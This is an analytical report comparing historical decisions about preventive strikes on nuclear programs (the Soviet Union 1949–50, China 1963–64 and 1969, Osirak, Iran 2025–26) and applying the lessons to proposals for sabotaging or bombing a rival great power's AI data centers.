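Perhaps leaders held back because they decided that the new weapons were bearable. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark thinks a leader's beliefs before taking office largely determine that judgment. In *Article Review 91*, Volpe (2018) reviews her article on Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. According to a Georgia Tech notice, her later book extends the argument to other American presidents and several Israeli prime ministers.

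In Whitlark's theory, leaders decline even to consider force when they believe both that the spread of nuclear weapons is generally not disastrous and that they can deter the particular rival. Kennedy believed neither. He had long feared accidents and a cascade of new nuclear states, and he doubted that anyone could deter Mao. Johnson was what Whitlark calls a "weak optimist", who trusted deterrence and did not feel threatened enough to accept the consequences of an attack.

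The comparison between Kennedy and Johnson is attractive because the target was the same and Johnson kept Kennedy's main foreign policy advisers, but Volpe finds several problems with it. Kennedy had already ordered studies of an attack, so Johnson had no need to order more, and Johnson may have rejected the options because he thought it was too late. The Gilpatric committee, which Johnson appointed, also looked at using force, though Whitlark does not count this as consideration by the government because the committee's members were outside advisers. Volpe adds that few American policymakers have been real optimists about the spread of nuclear weapons, so optimism can hardly explain why attacks have been so rare.

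A further problem is that in September 1964 Johnson approved an approach to the Soviets about "preventive military action", so it is hard to say he did not consider force. He also had access to Robert Johnson's analysis, while Kennedy probably never saw the first study and died before the second. The two presidents therefore differed in what they could have known as well as in what they believed. Whitlark's theory is more persuasive about how much force appealed to each president than about whether he considered it.

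McGeorge Bundy later wrote that Truman expected to keep a decisive lead for years, and so saw little reason for alarm before the Soviet test. After the test, NSC-68 predicted grave danger by 1954, which nobody could call tolerable in the way China's bomb was tolerable to Johnson. In 1969 Soviet leaders seem to have worried about China's future arsenal, but none of their known proposals included a demand that China give it up. They may have been resigned to it, dreaded it, or felt something in between.

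One influential theory holds that a bomb mainly protects its owner from invasion and is of little use for coercion, so powerful states should be fairly relaxed about new nuclear countries. Gavin (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Bomb* that American policy has often departed from this theory. Kennedy is an obvious example. Leaders do not automatically see a small arsenal as tolerable; they have to judge whether it is.

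Another approach, following Levy's work, is to ask how large a shift in power the leaders expected. By this measure, the temptation to attack was greatest in 1950, when NSC-68 predicted a Soviet arsenal that could cripple the United States. It was much weaker in 1964, when China was about to test its first device and the United States had 4,654 strategic warheads, according to *China versus the United States*.

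The United States had less reason to attack China in 1964 than the Soviet Union in 1950, but attacking would also have been less dangerous. In 1950 it would have had to fight the Soviet army in Europe, while in 1964 it was considering raids on a few plants in a country that could not reach American soil. The temptation and the danger fell together, so governments reached the same decision in very different situations. This may be fairly common between great powers, because the economic and military strength that makes a rival worth stopping also makes it dangerous to attack.

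### Partners and cheaper choices

The 1963–64 case is the only one in which a government seriously sought a partner for a strike and failed to get one. Truman's government had not looked for one, although it knew that its European allies would suffer most from a war. In 1969 the Soviets asked other governments how they would react to a strike, but the soundings were poorly suited to recruiting a partner. Even in Kennedy's case, the Pentagon responded to Khrushchev's rejection of Harriman's approach within days by asking for a plan to attack alone. The main value of a Soviet partner would have been to make a wider war less likely.

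Each government had alternatives to a strike. Truman and Eisenhower could build up American forces and strengthen their alliances, as Schweller would expect. President Johnson could rely on existing nuclear forces. According to Burr and Richelson, his administration also used trade controls to keep advanced equipment out of the Chinese program, and later officials cited a future Chinese missile threat to justify missile defenses. In 1969 Moscow could threaten China, offer talks and keep adding troops.

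Levy expects alternatives like these to weaken the motive for war. But a government almost always has some alternative, including doing nothing, so having one explains very little. The alternative has to seem good enough. Nitze's team thought a build-up would work, and Eisenhower adopted a cheaper version of deterrence after wondering whether the country could afford the expensive one. Robert Johnson thought existing American forces were ample. By October 1969, the Soviet alternative had worked at least well enough to start negotiations.

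### The explanations side by side

The verdicts below concern how much each reason probably contributed to the decision. Those for 1969 are the least certain.

| Explanation | Soviet Union, 1949–50 | China, 1963–64 | China, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack would not have worked | Strong: bombing would not have stopped the Soviet army or forced a surrender | Moderate: aircraft could hit the known plants, but China would rebuild | Moderate: a strike might miss weapons, and China could rebuild |
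| Retaliation or a wider war | Strong: Western Europe was exposed to the Soviet army | Strong: President Johnson feared another Korea | Strong: Soviet officials feared a long ground war |
| Wrong or politically impossible | Moderate: Truman and Nitze's team objected, but so did the military studies | Limited: officials worried about justifying a raid, and about the election | Weak: no known moral objection, though allies were unhelpful |
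| The new capability was tolerable | Weak after the Soviet test: NSC-68 expected grave danger | Strong for Johnson, absent for Kennedy | Unclear: Soviet leaders worried but did not demand disarmament |
| No partner would join | Weak: Washington did not seek one | Strong for Kennedy: he asked Moscow and it refused | Weak: the soundings probably had another purpose |
| A cheaper alternative existed | Strong: a build-up with allies | Strong: deterrence with existing forces | Strong: threats brought China to the table |

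In all three cases, officials feared a wider war, doubted that a strike would bring lasting success, and had a usable alternative. A partner's refusal mattered in one case. The belief that the new weapons were tolerable also mattered in one case, as far as anyone can tell. Moral objections are clear only in American policy toward the Soviet Union.

Fear of a wider war is the best single explanation. In Moscow's case, it is better documented than any other reason except the success of the threats, and it explains why Kennedy was interested in a Soviet partner. The fear weighed more heavily on leaders who expected a strike to bring only a few years of relief, because they had little reason to risk a war.

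The risk of war cannot explain everything by itself. Kennedy and Johnson faced much the same risk with China but felt very differently about a strike, so their beliefs about the bomb must have mattered too. This is consistent with Trachtenberg's point, quoted by Volpe, that people are drawn to preventive thinking only after "a certain political judgment" about whether they can manage the conflict. Kennedy had made that judgment about China and kept asking about an attack until his death, while Johnson made the opposite judgment.

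### Was restraint right?

Burr and Richelson think an attack on China would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good". They point out that China was cautious after 1964 and that its bomb may have hastened the reconciliation between Beijing and Washington, because Nixon believed that China's nuclear potential required a new approach.

Luck was part of the reason the nuclear powers fought no large-scale war with one another in the following decades, so the peace doesn't prove that restraint was wise. If living with the Soviet arsenal carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, the world would still have had a 67 percent chance of getting through forty years without one. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, it would have had a 96 percent chance. Someone who considered the two risks equally likely in 1949, and then saw forty years without nuclear war, should have put only 59 percent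 on the lower one. Peace was likely at either level of risk, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the choice was.

The better test is what officials could have known when they decided. For 1950, the case for war was stronger than its critics usually admit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a preventive war would have killed 10 million people and a later nuclear war 200 million. The preventive war would have saved lives on average if it lowered the chance of the later one by more than 5 percentage points. A yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to 33 percent over forty years, so the risk might have been large enough for a preventive war to lower it by that much.

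An American attack would probably not have removed the Soviet nuclear threat, because the Soviet government was likely to survive the bombing. To keep the country from building bombs, the United States would have had to conquer and occupy it, after losing most of Europe. A half-defeated Soviet Union would have kept working toward a larger arsenal, with far more reason to use it. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone says this is the usual result. The attacker creates the greater danger it wanted to escape, by deepening the rivalry and making the other side want revenge. Truman's refusal was right on the evidence he had, even if the following decades were more dangerous than they now look.

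The decision about China was harder to judge, because a conventional raid would have killed far fewer people and might have stayed limited. Nobody tried one, so "undoubtedly" is too strong. Still, the CIA and the State Department had predicted before the test that China would be cautious, so the case for President Johnson's restraint does not depend on hindsight. His analysts had also told him that the gain would be temporary. A raid that left China hostile and rebuilding underground would not have ruled out the disaster that worried Rathjens. On balance Johnson was right to hold back, though this is less certain than it is for the decision in 1950.

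Moscow was right not to bomb China in 1969, for its own sake as well as everyone else's. Its threats are harder to defend. They helped bring about talks, but they also led Lin Biao to put China's nuclear missiles on alert, and an accident that week could have started the war both governments wanted to avoid. If it had, historians would now cite 1969 as a warning against nuclear threats, even though the Soviet decisions up to that point would have been the same.

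### What three refusals cannot show

This report covers these three cases because none ended in an attack, so a reason for restraint that appears in all of them might also appear in cases where governments did attack. If governments that attacked were just as worried about retaliation, that worry alone can't explain why others held back. The three cases can show that a reason wasn't necessary for restraint, as the 1969 case does for democratic norms, but they can't show that any reason was sufficient.

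The three cases are not independent. The United States made the decision in two of them, and some of the same officials, such as Nitze, took part both times. By 1963 Americans had lived with a Soviet bomb for fourteen years, which must have made a Chinese one easier to imagine living with.

The reasons for restraint also tended to occur together. An attack that seemed unlikely to succeed was also likely to cause a wider war and hard to justify to allies. Gavin argues that the problems of method in studying nuclear decisions are severe enough to call for "intellectual humility". To separate the reasons, a historian would want a case in which one was missing. For example, only moral objections might have held back a government that could destroy a rival's program with little fear of retaliation, but neither Washington nor Moscow was ever in that position.

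## Why were some other nuclear programs bombed?

Governments have attacked nuclear programs more than a dozen times since 1941. In nearly every case the target had no nuclear weapons, and most of the attacks came during wars that had already begun.

### The record of attacks

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. It counts an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized force that never reached the plants, asked another country to help, or argued for a strike in private. Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev about China meets that standard, whatever he would have done if Khrushchev had agreed.

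Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes these attacks. The first target was a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, which Germany needed for its reactor work. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. Allied bombers set back production by a few months in November 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water away in 1944. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s. The United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant in 1993, and hit one more nuclear-related site in 1998.

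Fuhrmann also names seven pairs of countries in which one government seriously considered attacking the other's nuclear program but held back. One is the United States and China. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1967. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid before calling it off. Pakistan considered attacking Indian plants in 1984. South Korea considered a raid on North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon in 1991, and the United States considered one in 1994. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked Washington to help it attack a South African plant. Washington did not help, just as Khrushchev had not helped when Kennedy approached Moscow about China.

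*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime attacks on nuclear programs since 1941: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. They argue that each of these conditions makes the prospect of a rival's bomb more frightening. Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, for example, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

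The estimated effect of earlier fighting is large but imprecise. Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same coefficient, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of variables.

The study also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers. This probably conflicts less than it seems to with the best explanation for restraint toward the Soviet Union and China, the fear of a wider war. The study tries to explain serious consideration of strikes as well as attacks, and a government can consider a strike, then drop it because of the likely retaliation. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and few could have started a war catastrophic for the attacker. The finding therefore applies more to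 modest risks than to a war with a great power. Fuhrmann writes that Washington spared China and North Korea partly because it thought the military costs were too high.

His cases also qualify the finding that concern about international condemnation makes little difference. Indian officials gave it as a reason for not bombing Kahuta. In 2007 President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor anyway, and few leaders complained.

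*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) explains most outcomes by how far the program has progressed and what the rival's intelligence services know about it. In its model, a rival monitors the program and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. A cross-national study described by the Rising Powers Initiative likewise found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a bomb and drops sharply once it has one, but that study covers military conflict in general, not just attacks on nuclear plants.

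Israel's two raids do not fit the model easily, because neither Iraq nor Syria was close to a bomb. But Israel struck both reactors during or shortly before the last stages of construction. Waiting longer would have meant bombing a running reactor, which could have spread radioactive material. In 1963, American planners had ruled out attacking a running reactor at Baotou. An attacker may therefore have to act years before its rival has a weapon.

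### Do attacks slow a program?

In a companion study of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the peacetime raids delayed the target's program only modestly. The wartime attacks caused less delay, because many missed or the attackers did not know where the important plants were. In 1991, American aircraft never attacked some Iraqi facilities because nobody in Washington knew they existed. In 1964, American analysts had also misjudged which Chinese plants mattered.

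The raids that worked best came long before the target was close to a bomb. Such early raids are also the hardest to justify legally, because the danger is still remote. A government that waits until the threat is obvious will have more support, but it will face more plants, more trained people and perhaps a stock of fissile material.

*Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack*, a study by the British defense institute RUSI, notes that a government may bomb a nuclear program to show its displeasure and resolve as well as to delay the program. It finds that past attacks had significant limits as a way of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

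### Osirak

Israel's raid on Iraq is the usual example of a preventive strike that worked. In the mid-1970s Iraq tried to buy a French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a 70-megawatt research reactor, which was much less suited to making plutonium. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) describes how Israel then attacked the project twice. In 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a plant in France, damaging the reactor cores before delivery. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun operating. Israel had no casualties. According to Fuhrmann, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

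Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's program by as much as 15 years. Whether he was right depends first on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The table uses estimates that Reiter collected and assumes that a first bomb needs 8 kilograms of plutonium.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
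|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |

The CIA thought that Iraq could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms by surrounding the core with uranium, but that inspectors or the French would probably notice. Reiter thinks they would have noticed any serious attempt to make plutonium. Workers would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to get enough for one weapon, while French technicians worked at the site every day. The reactor would also have used more fuel than its research required, and France could have stopped supplying the fuel. Critics pointed out that Iraq had shut out international inspectors for a few months in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed, and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

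After the raid, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that the reactor was destroyed. The KGB taught Iraqi engineers how to disguise and disperse their plants.

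Jeremy Tamsett makes what Reiter considers the best case that the raid worked. Iraq had to give up plutonium and learn to enrich uranium, which was harder, and it still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraqi engineers had not solved several bomb design problems by then, so Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 with either material. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

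Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. She calls Iraq's earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized" in a passage quoted by USC Dornsife. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, concludes that Iraq meant to use the reactor for learning, not to make plutonium for weapons.

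Reiter, by contrast, says Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. His source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people who knew the program accused of exaggeration, so Braut-Hegghammer's account is probably better. If she is right, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to produce a bomb and gave Hussein a reason to try much harder. He might have started a serious program anyway during his war with Iran, in which case the slower route would have helped Israel. But Iraq still got close to a bomb after the raid, until the 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped it.

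### Iran since June 2025

In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, for two reasons. Neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran, and an attack would probably not achieve much because Iran's plants were scattered and possibly hidden. Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in 2024, which weakened the first reason, but the second still applied.

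Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the war on 22 June. American B-2 bombers dropped GBU-57 bombs, which can penetrate deeply buried targets, and a submarine fired Tomahawk missiles. The targets were the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired at an American air base in Qatar after giving a warning, and killed nobody there. The war ended after 12 days.

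Official estimates of how long the strike delayed Iran's program varied widely. The Defense Intelligence Agency's early figure was three to six months, according to *Strategic Counterfactual Modeling of Deep-Target Airstrike Systems via Intervention-Aware Spatio-Causal Graph Networks* (2025). On 2 July 2025 the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in late June that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Both could have been right, because Grossi was talking about restarting some machines and the Pentagon about the whole program.

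All these estimates depend on what happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent on the day Israel attacked. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency treats 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so with further enrichment it could supply about ten. As of its report of 1 September 2026, the agency still could not establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Bombing can wreck the plants that enriched the uranium, but if the material survived, Iran would need only a small plant to finish enriching it.

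A second war began on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first ended. By 2 March attackers had damaged Natanz and struck underground nuclear sites, according to the timeline in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which also mentions reports that they had killed Iran's leadership. The fighting put nuclear sites in Iran and Israel at risk, including the Bushehr power plant and Dimona (Salon, 2026).

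The short interval between the wars suggests that the attackers did not think the first attack had settled the matter. It doesn't prove that the first attack failed, since they had wider aims in 2026.

The attacks also made the program harder to monitor. Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors at the end of June 2025 (Anadolu Ajansı, *UAEA'dan, "İran’da zenginleştirilmiş uranyumu doğrulamak için nükleer tesislere erişim" çağrısı*). Inspections of enrichment sites were a key part of an interim deal between the United States and Iran in June 2026, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). But that same week Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let inspectors in (The Express Tribune, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). In mid-September Grossi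 said his inspectors had been given virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months (Israel National News, 2026). On 27 October he was still asking for access, and the agency had not been able to visit key sites since the first war (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that bombing a country that already knew how to make fissile material could speed up its work on a bomb and push that work underground. Without inspections, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Iran has done this. The attacks may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years or only by months.

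### Attacked and spared programs compared

The table compares the main cases. "Protector" means a great power that might plausibly have fought for the target.

| Program | Could it retaliate gravely? | Did it have a bomb? | How concentrated were its plants? | Protector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | Yes, but it was already at war | No | One key plant in Norway | Itself a great power | Attacked |
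| Iraq, 1981 | No | No | One main reactor | None | Attacked |
| Iraq, 1991 | Somewhat, but it was already at war | No | Many sites, some unknown | None | Attacked |
| Syria, 2007 | Not without great risk to itself | No | One reactor | None | Attacked |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Somewhat, with missiles | No | Several sites, some underground | None | Attacked |
| Soviet Union, 1949–50 | Yes, in Western Europe | From August 1949 | Several sites | Itself a great power | Spared |
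| China, 1963–64 | Yes, in Asia | From October 1964 | Few plants | Perhaps the Soviet Union | Spared |
| China, 1969 | Yes, in a land war | Yes | Few plants, but also weapons | None | Spared |
| South Africa, 1970s | No | Not yet | A few key plants | None | Spared |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Yes, against India | Not at first | One key plant | Perhaps the United States | Spared |
| North Korea, 1994 | Yes, against South Korea | Uncertain | One main site | Perhaps China | Spared |

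The clearest difference between the programs that were bombed and those that were not is whether the country could retaliate gravely. Germany could, but the Allies were already fighting it, so bombing one more plant could not start a war. In the simple test for a preventive strike, q × W is close to zero for an attacker already fighting an all-out war, and C is also low, which helps explain why most attacks happened in wartime.

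North Korea is the most useful comparison because it was poor and weak and had most of its program at one site. But its army could do enormous damage to South Korea. "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south," General Gary Luck warned, in a remark quoted by Reiter. William Perry, the US secretary of defense, later said his government had been ready to risk a war, so the threat of retaliation did not rule out an attack. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis before the US government had to decide whether to attack.

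Programs that had not yet produced a bomb were easier to attack, but that did not make an attack likely. China had no bomb in 1963, and Pakistan had none when India first considered bombing Kahuta, yet neither was attacked. Concentrating a program in a few plants affects whether an attack would succeed more than whether one happens. Nobody bombed China's few plants, while Israel and the United States attacked Iran's scattered ones. Protection is the hardest of the four factors to judge, because nobody knows what Moscow, Washington or Beijing would have done to protect these countries.

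The South African case shows that a government also needs a strong enough motive to attack. South Africa could hardly have hurt the Soviet Union, but Moscow apparently gave up the idea of striking its nuclear program when Washington would not help. Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings suggest that an attack was unlikely from the start because the two countries had no history of war with each other.

These comparisons involve only a few cases, and several of the judgments in the table are debatable. The countries also differed in other ways. For example, Israel attacked in three of the cases, and its leaders may be more willing than most to use force against nuclear programs.

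No government has ever tried to stop a nuclear-armed great power's nuclear program by attacking it. Iraq came closest to attacking a nuclear-armed country's program in 1991, when it fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, but they landed far from the site. Israel is also not a great power, and Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition. The Allies attacked Germany's heavy water supply during the Second World War, when Germany was a great power but had no bomb.

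The lack of such an attack is weaker evidence than it may seem, because governments have had few occasions to try one. Britain and France built their bombs as American allies, and the Soviet Union could not have stopped the American program in 1945. Only the Soviet Union and China were great powers that developed nuclear weapons while facing an enemy strong enough to attack them, and in both cases their enemies considered an attack.

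## What does this history imply for force against a major power's AI program?

Some researchers now expect governments to threaten force to keep a rival from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks), or recommend that they do so. These researchers mostly have the United States and China in mind. Both are great powers with nuclear weapons, so the decisions of 1950, 1964 and 1969 are better guides than the raids on Iraq and Syria.

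### Who proposes force, and how

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, predicts that great powers would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate the world through AI. Attackers would probably start with cyberattacks on the data centers where companies train and run AI systems. If those failed, they might bomb the data centers or their power supply. Responding to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage without acting, and that the threat of sabotage could be made stabilizing. Supporters call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They often describe the sabotage as preemptive, but most of it would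 be preventive, because the rival would not be about to attack.

Others want an international ban on superintelligence, with force as a last resort. In TIME magazine in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called on governments to stop very large training runs everywhere. He wrote that they should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban, even in a country that had not signed the agreement and even at some risk of nuclear war. The plan resembles Bertrand Russell's ultimatum over atomic energy. But Russell gave that up once the Soviet Union had the bomb, and both of the countries that lead in AI have had nuclear weapons for decades.

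A more cautious proposal is to plan for an attack without recommending one. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes urges the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. One option is a military strike on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. A French news article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes calling this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Wilkins (2026) gave the proposal a more alarming headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, which is accurate but incomplete, because studying an option is weak evidence of an intent to use it.

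According to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), the American arms analyst William Hartung said that bombing data centers over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless, and he warned of a war between two nuclear powers.

As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly threatened force against the other's AI projects. However, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. Most attacks on nuclear plants also took place during wars that had already begun.

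### The argument in three claims

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into three claims. For simplicity, it assumes that the United States is ahead and China might attack, although the roles could be reversed.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI development.
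3. If China attacks, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney draws two separate conclusions from these claims. The first is a prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because Chinese threats or attacks will stop it. The second is a recommendation that people try to get both countries to advance slowly together while each remains able to sabotage the other, which Delaney considers the safest likely path. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is a terrible idea.

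Delaney puts the first claim at about 70 percent and the other two at about 60 percent each, assuming the earlier claims hold. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that this rivalry will slow AI development by at least six months. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). People on both sides of the debate should worry most about this outcome, though it would not have to end in a world war.

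The nuclear cases bear most directly on the second claim. Nitze's team in 1950 and Kennedy in 1963 both expected a rival's weapons to gravely endanger the United States, but the United States attacked neither rival. On that record, Delaney's 60 percent estimate looks far too high for a missile attack, but it also covers milder actions. His list runs from cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage and the assassination of leading researchers to conventional missile strikes, small nuclear strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks the likelihood falls steeply as the severity rises. American planners in the 1960s had no equivalent of a cyberattack, and the closest option they studied was a commando raid from Taiwan.

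The third claim has less support. Companies in both countries are already building the most capable AI they can, so a threat meant to make them stop would be compellence, although MAIM's supporters call it deterrence. Compellence is usually harder. The Soviet threats of 1969 were a rare success, but they only got China to drop a precondition for talks.

### Six factors compared

The table compares the factors that mattered in the nuclear cases with the situation in AI.

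| Factor | In the nuclear cases | For American or Chinese AI | Effect on the case for a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible threshold | A test left radioactive debris | Nobody agrees what the sign would be | Weaker: harder to time or justify |
| Targets | A few large plants | Many large data centers, and software that engineers can copy | Weaker, and getting weaker with dispersal |
| Delay | Four to five years at best for China in 1964 | Perhaps months | Usually weaker, but stronger in a close race |
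| Retaliation | Mostly conventional | Nuclear, conventional and cyber | Much weaker for open attacks, less so for covert ones |
| Partners | Moscow refused Kennedy | The most useful partner is also the likely target | Weaker, though an agreement could replace the strike |
| Is the capability tolerable? | Leaders disagreed | Experts disagree even more | Possibly much stronger |

### Recognizing the threshold

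Washington learned of the first Soviet nuclear test because aircraft with paper filters had collected radioactive debris from it. Even so, some senior officials did not believe that the American monopoly was over, according to an essay by West Point's Modern War Institute. The essay expects the evidence to be less clear when someone builds superintelligence. Neither side is likely to know exactly when a rival's AI has started to improve itself in a rapid loop, and people may accept only gradually that superintelligence exists.

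Satellites can show a data center and its power lines, but not what its owners are training inside. American analysts had the same problem in 1964 with their photographs of Baotou and Lanzhou.

Measurements might take the place of a visible test. In the CNAS report, Stokes recommends that the US government find a way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading AI systems. But a rival's developers could keep their best results secret, and even a perfect benchmark would depend on companies running it honestly and reporting the score. Such reporting might work between companies that have agreed to cooperate, but a general choosing targets could not rely on it.

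Critics of MAIM emphasize this point. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that mutual assured destruction has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists a clearly communicated red line among the conditions for successful deterrence and concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet those conditions. A country could also add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

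Delaney reasonably answers that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still makes it more careful. An attacker could also begin with small acts of sabotage to show where its limits are. But this answer only addresses deterrence. If deterrence fails, leaders still have to choose when to attack, and uncertainty does not make that choice easier.

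It is hard to predict how uncertainty would affect leaders' decisions. According to a RAND abstract reproduced in UNDEF's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, it could make preventive pressure especially strong, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot see clearly. In 1964, uncertainty mostly favored waiting.

The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies and governments cut corners. On preventive strikes, Kreps has a point about openness, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less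 reason to assume the worst. Her case for speed is weaker, because a fast race leaves less time to check whether an alarm is false.

### What a strike could destroy

Data centers are a little like the uranium plant at Lanzhou, because they are huge, expensive and impossible to move, and they use a lot of electricity. Delaney notes that computing power is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy.

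The computing infrastructure behind AI is much larger than China's nuclear industry ever was. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the 2026 spending of America's largest technology companies on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of the country's output. Worldwide, companies and governments were due to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers. An attacker who wanted to stop American AI today would need a campaign rather than the lone airplane that Kennedy imagined, and would have to know which of many similar buildings mattered.

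A trained AI system is a file that engineers can copy to another building before an attack, much as a truck could carry a bomb away from the plant that made it. Most of the researchers would survive and keep what they had learned. Bombing could therefore limit how many copies of a system a country can run and how soon it can train the next one, but it could not reliably remove a system that already exists. That is a reason to attack early, when the danger is least certain, and nuclear reactors posed the same dilemma.

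The targets will probably get harder to hit. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026), written after data centers became military targets, argues that governments should disperse data centers and treat them as critical infrastructure. Delaney adds that a country under attack might move its AI work into hardened underground sites or train a single system across many sites.

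MAIM conflicts with what governments normally do. According to Delaney, its supporters should want data centers in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and less than the best cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening. A government would need unusual trust to leave its most valuable industry exposed on purpose. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq hid its nuclear program.

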